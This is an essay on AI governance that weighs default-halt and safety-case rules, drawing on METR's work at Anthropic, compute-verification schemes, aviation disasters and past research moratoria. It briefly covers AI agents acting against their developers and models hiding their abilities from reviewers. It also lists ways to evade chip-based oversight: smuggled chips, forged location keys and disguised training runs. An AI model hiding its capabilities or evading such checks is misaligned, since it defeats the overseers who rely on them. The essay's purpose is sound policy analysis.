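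Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had started. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

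Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI's known arrangements are less extensive. The three-week test of its monitoring covered the system as it was in July, before the promise.

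Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no regulator's powers behind it. If its staff see something alarming, they can tell the company and publish, but they can't stop the work. Under a default-halt rule, embedded evaluators could report directly to the reviewer, who could suspend the approval.

Embedded evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their views or hope for a job there, so a law should rotate evaluators and limit their moves to jobs at the company. Embedding evaluators also gives hackers another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Access is also of little use without skill. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, EconoTimes reported.

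### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what a reviewer can learn with deep access, and how little of it may reach the public. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

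*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Those dates matter for any rule on internal use, because the public may not hear of a model until long after staff start using it. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

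Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they worked about 12 times faster with the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people who write code much faster may still have to wait for training runs.

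Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling. Even after eleven weeks of unusually good access, the range was 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether the company has reached that threshold. If a doubling were the limit, the decision would therefore have depended on the burden of proof. A rule that requires evidence of danger before halting development would have let Anthropic continue, while a rule that halts development unless the developer shows it is safe would have stopped it.

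Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced for the embedded team. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That study was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, whereas the later one was about how to make AI research go faster, which is probably what companies most want to keep from their rivals.

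The company redacted the details because they could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, especially for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but not to keep them from a reviewer. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second team might interpret it differently, so it should also see the unredacted evidence.

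Secrecy has a drawback even if reviewers see everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could check. Researchers can't develop those standards if the evidence stays hidden. A law could require developers to publish redacted evidence after a delay, once it no longer helps competitors much.

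METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows why a reviewer needs the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which could decide the case under a default-halt rule.

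### Finding development without an approved case

A developer could also avoid review by training a model in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how governments could detect this. They mainly had in mind states such as the United States and China checking each other, but thought many of the methods would also work for a state checking its own companies.

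They would track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. The method has four steps:

1. Inspectors count the chips at the factory or in declared data centres, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, the chips report their own location, which servers around the world check by timing the replies.
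2. Inspectors set aside computers that couldn't support a large training run.
3. Each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.
4. The data centre shows that too few unexplained chip-hours are left for a forbidden run.

A hypothetical example shows how thoroughly inspectors must account for chip use. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of these, the remaining 44 million are too few for the run, but if they can account for only 90 per cent, the remaining 88 million are enough.

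Better training methods could defeat this check. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computation, 44 million chip-hours will be enough, and inspectors will have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chip-hours. Distributed training, which splits a run among many sites, is an even bigger problem. Ten such data centres, each with 5 per cent of its chip-hours unexplained, have 438 million spare chip-hours between them, enough for six runs of the original size. Scher and Thiergart warned that inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

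One countermeasure is to limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, which takes little data, but it couldn't efficiently exchange the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see anyone's code. Another option is to put a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

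A determined state could get around some of these measures. It could smuggle chips before anyone counts them, or extract the secret key a chip uses to prove its location and then fake the location. It could also disguise a training run as permitted work, and inspectors who looked only at power consumption would probably struggle to tell the difference. Scher and Thiergart still thought countries could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. But most of their methods needed years of development, and all needed some cooperation from the country under inspection.

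These methods are also better at finding large training runs than at checking whether a developer is following its safety case. Scher and Thiergart used the size of a run as a stand-in because the science of AI safety was too immature to say much about verifying the case itself. A developer could make an approved model more dangerous with a little more training, which might not show up in the chip-hours.

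Secure hardware could confirm that the model in use is the one reviewers tested. Inspectors would also need to know about every running copy, which is easier if strong security keeps the model's parameters inside a few monitored data centres. Scher and Thiergart expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for breaches that leave no trace in the hardware. A default-halt law should therefore protect and reward employees who report unapproved work, and let them take confidential evidence to the reviewer.

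## The objection that weak cases would be approved

Inspections and whistleblowers can catch a developer that avoids review, but they don't help if the reviewer approves a bad case. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) predicts that this would happen. The essay appeared on 30 November on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. It considers a rule that requires a company, before deploying a model, to convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns. This is a default-halt rule in which deployment is the covered activity.

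### Why blocking deployments may not be enough

Westover first supposes that reviewers have a magic box that shows, without error, whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. A government that relied only on the box would still miss several dangers.

One risk is that spies could steal a company's training methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never built one itself. Westover thinks AI companies' security is too weak to prevent this, and cites recent break-ins at Anthropic by outside researchers. The essay concedes that weak security may not justify a pause today, since companies could continue until their models can help secure their systems, and pause then.

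Blocking dangerous deployments might also come too late. Westover compares relying on it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, because a driver who knows exactly where the edge is can still go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected.

A promise to stop later also makes it harder for companies and countries to coordinate. A company that slows down now visibly puts itself at a disadvantage, which gives others a reason to believe it is serious. If it only promises to stop when things become dangerous, the pause may surprise everyone and leave too little time for an international agreement.

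The rule would give companies a reason to keep models in-house and to avoid tests, such as hacking exercises, in which a model might do something alarming. The public would then know less about what the strongest models can do.

### Why reviewers might say yes

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on judgement, and their decisions would be confusing and controversial. Tests might well produce no strong evidence of danger even when the risk is high. Money and national prestige would create strong pressure to approve models, so Westover expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

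Westover in effect predicts that reviewers under pressure would start asking for proof of danger before refusing anything. The rule would then halt development only when danger was shown, even though no one had amended it.

Honest reviewers can also approve weak cases. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 despite inadequate evidence, relying on other things it knew. That was probably reasonable, but a reviewer who often fills gaps in a developer's case no longer makes the developer carry the burden of proof.

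Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, supports Westover's point about the science. Long is a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York. These engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions in which people will use it. Long argues that applying such methods to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems.

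Westover adds two smaller objections. Without settled standards, regulators could favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety. The rule might also halt work for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. The same rule could be both too lenient and too strict, because a reviewer without clear standards could easily be lenient with one company and strict with the next.

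### Limiting the pace of research instead

Westover thinks there is already enough evidence that developing AI at maximum speed is unsafe, so governments should slow research now, without waiting for a science of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways to do this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes the pause and minimum shares, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes the research cap.

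| Limit | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving its models, for example by spending all its computing power on serving customers |
| Minimum shares | Spend, say, at least 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes |
| Research cap | Spend no more than 15 per cent on making models more capable |
| Age limit | Use only models at least six months old (Westover) or nine months old (the August proposal) for AI research |
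| Cut-off date | Use no model made after January 2026 for AI research |

Under a research cap, companies would log every job on their chips, and an independent auditor would check the totals. In the plan's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on research to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year.

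Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives some reason to think a cap would work. METR had attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. One model that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

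(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With labour unchanged, cutting the computing share from 64 to 15 per cent would roughly halve the speed of progress, multiplying it by (15 ÷ 64)^0.45, or about 0.52.

A cap's great advantage over a safety case is that it requires no theory of what makes a model safe. But it involves no check of the models themselves, so a company could stay under 15 per cent and still release a model that helps people make weapons. An age limit has the same weakness, because the model becomes available for research after six months regardless of what testers have found.

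Auditors of a cap would have to make judgement calls too. Larsen and Dean admit that research that makes models more capable is hard to define, with many edge cases. Lifland and colleagues would avoid some of these disputes by requiring companies to publish the code and results of anything they count as safety research, which would discourage them from hiding valuable advances under that label. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says limits on computing power look fairly easy to game. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

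elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with an age limit, because the cap slows research at once and the age limit does more in the long run. Westover would use the time gained to protect companies against hackers working for states, develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. If that failed, the United States would sabotage Chinese development to extend its lead, a step that carries obvious dangers of its own.

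The group doesn't reject risk-based rules in principle. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors, but that it would need more preparation and be easier for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse. Their example limit was a 1 per cent existential risk per month, or about 11 per cent a year, far looser than any threshold in *Affirmative safety*. Lifland also wrote on 1 December that the government should be able to block training, internal use and release, because contested judgements by officials are better than trusting companies to judge themselves. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether safety cases can be the main safeguard now.

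### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

Britain's Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, entered service in 1969. A design change that year, and two more over the next two decades, created a risk that fuel would reach a pipe at about 400 degrees inside the fuselage. That part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system, and the crew couldn't reach it in flight.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the inquiry into the loss of one of these aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary, which describes how the safety case failed:

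1. New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The people preparing this one assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.
2. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, listed the hazards but left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hot pipe was both.
3. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
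4. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.
5. The defence ministry's project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully either. It classified the leftover hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the pipe "Tolerable".
6. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.
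7. On 2 September 2006, fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, most likely after overflowing during refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he added that the sign-off took place during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed. *The Nimrod Review* describes a ministry organisation under heavy pressure to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years.

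The Nimrod case strongly supports Westover's fear of a stamp of approval, but the danger in that case was well understood. Any engineer could have explained why fuel shouldn't touch a pipe at 400 degrees. Reviewers of frontier models would face similar pressure and would also have to judge dangers that nobody understands as well as fire.

The ministry ordered the safety case, accepted it and operated the aircraft, so it was largely reviewing itself. The aircraft also kept flying while the safety case was unfinished. Grounding it until someone accepted the case would have given everyone a reason to finish, but during a war it might also have led them to approve the case even sooner.

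### The 737 MAX and delegated review

The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner, could not carry passengers until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it. American aircraft certification relies more on detailed rules than on a single safety case, but it is a default-halt rule, and under it the FAA approved an aircraft with a fatal flaw.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. It had promised airlines that existing 737 pilots wouldn't need simulator training. According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present the software as a minor change.

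Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and let it act at low speeds. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing didn't share this result with the FAA.

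The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. Key FAA officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, a flight-control program, on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and 189 people died. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The burden of proof had in effect reversed once the aircraft was approved, because the FAA now wanted a reason to ground it.

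The 737 MAX case is closer than the Nimrod case to what Westover expects. Boeing, under competitive pressure, left out unfavourable evidence, and some of the reviewers were its own employees. An AI regulator would take the same risk if it let developers' staff review their own companies' models.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The Nimrod and 737 MAX disasters show how approval can fail, but they don't show how often it does, because disasters prompt long inquiries while flaws that a good safety case catches during design rarely make the news.

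In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Most of the papers she found offered opinions or advice on writing a case, and no data on whether the method works. A good study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and governments usually introduce safety cases along with other reforms. When Britain introduced safety cases after Piper Alpha, it also changed the regulator, and operators rebuilt equipment, so the later fall in oil and gas leaks could have several causes.

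There is better evidence that the same faults recur. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms, later led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people. He heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their cases, and that auditors checked paperwork without checking what happened in practice. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in response to the Nimrod inquiry. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that the Authority's audits found people still understood safety cases poorly. Too often, a case was just a collection of evidence, with no argument connecting it to the claim of safety.

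The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is more encouraging. It began after the *Thresher* sank in 1963, and it requires documentary proof for each part that keeps water out or helps a submarine recover from flooding. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 since then, but it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified. Better submarines must explain some of the improvement. SUBSAFE isn't a safety case regime in the British sense, and it covers a single hazard that engineers understand well. It is good evidence that a strict approval rule can survive decades of pressure, but only where reviewers know what proof to ask for.

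Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that people would stop assuming the equipment was safe. He also wanted them to be short, readable and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate it. He complained that consultants produced long documents partly to justify their invoices. AI can now write such documents almost for free, so a limit on length would be a sensible part of an AI rule.

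### Requiring approval for training and internal use

Much of Westover's argument about deployment is an argument against a rule that starts too late. If a developer also needs approval before training and before internal use, reviewers can check its security while there is still time to prevent a theft, and the developer can't avoid review by keeping a model in-house. According to elifland and romeo, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use over limiting research computing power, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

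annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a simple way to make time for such a review. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. If the clock started only when the developer filed, it would gain nothing by hiding a model from the auditor. The wait would also make it harder for a company to rush a reviewer.

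Earlier approval only partly addresses the worry about stopping too late. It helps to keep each approved step small enough that development can still be stopped after a mistake. The reviewer should also choose the tests, since a developer might otherwise skip the ones most likely to go badly.

Thieves could still steal research ideas that don't depend on any particular training run, unless the law also set security standards for the whole company. Earlier approval also does little for international coordination, because a company that keeps passing its reviews never has to slow down and so never shows rivals that it would.

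### Refusing when the science is missing

A law could require reviewers to refuse any case that relies on a claim nobody knows how to test. If reviewers followed it, this rule would prevent unprincipled approvals, although it is unclear whether any case would pass. But Westover's prediction is about how people behave under pressure. The 1938 drug law also required officials to refuse inconclusive applications, and it still took an unusually stubborn official to keep thalidomide off the market.

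Pressure is unlikely to sway a regulator's decision when anyone can check the grounds for refusal. The law could make an approval invalid if any serious hazard remains unresolved, if the reviewers haven't certified that they read the evidence, or if the model has changed since they assessed it. The first two rules would have stopped the Nimrod safety case, and the third might have caught the late change to MCAS. None of these rules would catch a complete and up-to-date safety case that is wrong because nobody understands the model.

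### Rewarding reviewers for finding faults

Paying reviewers for each serious fault that a second team confirms would give them a reason to look harder, even if they hoped to work for the developer later. Congress took a more modest approach after the 737 MAX crashes. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and makes it illegal for their managers to interfere with that work.

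A regulator could also measure how good its reviewers are by planting faults in cases before they see them, a method that software engineers have used to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose it plants 10 faults, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of real faults is

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

so the reviewers have probably missed about three. Comparing detection rates across companies' cases could also reveal favouritism.

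Rewards and planted faults work well against laziness and conflicts of interest, which were prominent in both aircraft disasters. They help much less when the science needed to judge safety doesn't exist yet. A regulator can plant only kinds of fault it already knows about, so a reviewer could find all 10 and still miss a model that hides its abilities in a way nobody has imagined. Rewards should also depend on severity, because reviewers paid by the fault would otherwise spend their time on trivial ones.

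No reply fully makes up for the missing science, so it makes sense to combine safety cases with a limit on research speed. Leicht thinks pacing AI sustainably will take resource limits, safety standards and speed limits, introduced in sequence. If reviewers approved a dangerous model by mistake, a speed limit would give them longer to notice before a more capable successor arrived, though it would not make them better at spotting such a model in the first place.

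## The objection that the rule is a permanent ban

While Westover expects reviewers to approve too much, other critics expect them to approve nothing. Nobody can currently show, to a demanding standard, that a highly capable model is safe, so a law that requires developers to show this forbids them to build one. The critics doubt that the halt would end even if the science improved, because people would blame the regulator for any disaster it let through, but hardly anyone would notice a cure that came ten years late. They conclude that a default-halt rule is a permanent ban, and that its supporters never have to defend it as one.

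Wasil met this objection as soon as he proposed reversing the burden of proof in 2023, and he answered that a duty to show safety is quite different from a ban. The difference depends on why developers would fail to show it. They might fail because nobody could ever show safety, because nobody knows how to yet, or because the regulator would reject good cases.

### If nobody could ever show safety

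Some people think it is impossible in principle to show that an AI is safe. An AI might hide its intentions from any test, and a perfect test seems mathematically impossible. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no single method can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it will behave in a given way.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works on every program. A reviewer doesn't need such a method, because the reviewer can refuse any program that nobody knows how to judge. People have proved a good deal about particular programs. In 2009, for example, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. But seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code, while a frontier model has billions of parameters, and nobody has written a precise specification of safe behaviour for it to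 meet.

But a default-halt rule doesn't have to demand proof. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He says people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building it has large downsides too. Amodei similarly thinks the risks of AI in general will never be exactly zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small".

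The objection succeeds against a rule with an extremely low risk limit, such as 1 in 10 million a year, which a single safety argument can't support. A limit that nobody could ever meet is a ban, and legislatures should debate it as one.

### If nobody can show it yet

The claim that developers can't show that their systems are safe today is much harder to answer, because many supporters of safety cases agree with it. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems. They think learning how will take significant research into new techniques.

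The rule would still allow a lot of AI development, since inability arguments can succeed for less capable models and a well-drafted rule wouldn't cover most AI systems at all. But that doesn't help the companies at the frontier, whose models are its main target.

Other supporters accept the result. If nobody can show that a system won't kill everyone, they see that as the reason for the halt rather than an objection to it. Lifland thinks the main goal should be to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. He doesn't expect them to know this within a year or two, even if AI speeds up safety research. He thinks the slowdown will have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so countries will probably have to agree on it. He reads Amodei as believing a slowdown in the United States alone could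 be enough.

Supporters of the rule can consistently accept the halt, so a critic who says that nobody can show safety must also argue that waiting would do more harm than good. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year halt would then mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 0.37 per cent of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.37 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by more than 7 points.

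Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent could support a halt of decades, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should refuse any halt longer than about three years, even if it removed the danger completely. Counting future generations would favour a much longer halt, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. But for anyone who cares mostly about people alive today, the length of the halt matters a great deal.

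The length of the halt depends on how quickly researchers learn to show that development is safe. In the next table, their chance of succeeding is assumed to be the same every year.

| Chance of success each year | Average wait | Chance that the halt is still in force after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 36% |
| 10% | 10 years | 12% |
| 20% | 5 years | 1% |

A halt can reduce the yearly chance that developers show their systems are safe if it keeps safety researchers away from the models they need to study. If the chance fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the average wait for the halt to end would double.

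A long halt may also become harder to lift, because chips would keep improving. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years. The first models after the halt might then be far more capable than the last ones before it, which would give the regulator good reason to hesitate. One remedy is to limit how much larger each new training run can be than the last approved one, so that lifting the halt doesn't release ten years of progress at once.

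### If the regulator refuses good cases

Even if a developer can show that its system is safe, a regulator could rationally refuse to approve it, because the regulator may bear nearly all the blame for a disaster and almost none for a lost benefit.

Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a disaster, and suppose the disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the model would otherwise do good. The public gains from approval if

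(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 1,000

which is true when *p* is below about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that the regulator takes all the blame for a disaster but only 1 per cent of the blame for a lost benefit. To protect itself, it will approve the model only if

(1 − *p*) × 0.01 > *p* × 1,000

or when *p* is below about 1 in 100,000. It would refuse every model between those two figures, although the public would be better off with them.

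The history of nuclear power gives critics some support. Building reactors has remained legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Regulation doesn't explain all of this, since expensive construction and cheap gas also contributed. The German government announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The moratorium turned into a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

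But regulators don't always behave this way. The FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, under a law that has put the burden of proof on companies since 1962. Part of the reason is that people can get angry about lost benefits once they know what they are missing. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

Plenty of people would complain about a refusal, including rich AI companies, their investors and governments that want to win the AI race. For now, Westover's fear that reviewers will give in seems more realistic than the fear that they will never approve anything, though a serious AI disaster could quickly change that.

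### Halts that ended and halts that lasted

Four well-known halts give some idea of what makes the difference.

| Halt | Condition for ending it | Who could lift it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | A conference to assess the risks | The scientists, who had stopped voluntarily | Work resumed under strict guidelines |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | A new policy on such research | The US government | Funding resumed, with reviews of individual projects |
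| New genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU, from 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | National ministers and the European Commission | Imports resumed in 2004, but cultivation hardly did |
| Commercial whaling, adopted in 1982 | None, only a promise to review the decision by 1990 | Three-quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission | Still in force |

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment, described in *Trust in Science*. One put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,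 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, which was the first voluntary one in the history of science.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, and two of the organisers later admitted that they had few data for a scientifically defensible judgement (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*). The scientists instead agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, then issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required strict containment for others.

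Officials loosened the guidelines as evidence accumulated. By 1995 scientists had done millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Most of the experiments needed no regulation, and some were taught in good high schools. Berg and Singer credit officials' willingness to start with strict rules and relax them over time, and contrast this with rules that stay in place after a risk has turned out to be minimal.

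The exit was contentious, however. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the agreement set off half a decade of angry conflict, in which opponents asked courts to forbid the research, and towns, states and Congress debated laws to govern it.

Asilomar is good evidence that a halt can end, but not that it will end safely. The people who lifted the moratorium wanted to do the experiments and had little data when they decided. They turned out to be right about the danger, but the same process might well have let the work resume even if some of the organisms had been dangerous.

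The pause on gain-of-function research followed a more formal process. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. This initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH exempted ten of them during the pause. The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, took advice from a biosecurity board and wrote a new policy. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began sending the riskiest proposals to a review panel. This replaced a moratorium on a whole class of research with a requirement that individual projects get approval, though the requirement applied only to projects seeking federal funding.

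In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

The European halt on GM crops is the most troubling precedent for supporters of a default-halt rule, because EU law on GM crops was already such a rule. A company could apply for approval of its crop and submit evidence that it was safe. But the EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. The Commission could have approved crops when ministers were deadlocked, but it did not.

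The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. A month later the Commission approved a sweetcorn for import, and many more import approvals followed. Permission to grow GM crops was harder to get. A company applied in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and the EU's scientific advisers repeatedly found it unlikely to cause harm. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments were opposed, and the Commission still didn't approve it. The company could in principle pass the safety test, but politicians could refuse approval for reasons the test didn't cover.

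The whaling moratorium shows how little a promised review can achieve. The International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to consider other limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious way to calculate sustainable catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But members never agreed on the inspection rules needed to use it, and many oppose whaling regardless of how many whales there are. In 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to resume commercial whaling. Japan left the following year and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

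A lasting halt can be justified. Catch limits had failed badly before the whaling moratorium, and several whale populations have recovered since. The moratorium is a bad model only for a legislature that wants its halt to end when the science allows.

In both halts that ended, the people who had to write the new rules wanted the research to continue. In both that lasted, many of the people with a vote objected for reasons that no safety evidence could address, and the voting rules made it hard to overrule them. These cases suggest that a written exit condition is of little use unless someone has both the power and a duty to lift the halt once the condition is met. But four famous cases can't establish a general law, and the two halts that ended affected mostly researchers rather than a large industry.

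### Scientific consensus or a test that one developer can pass

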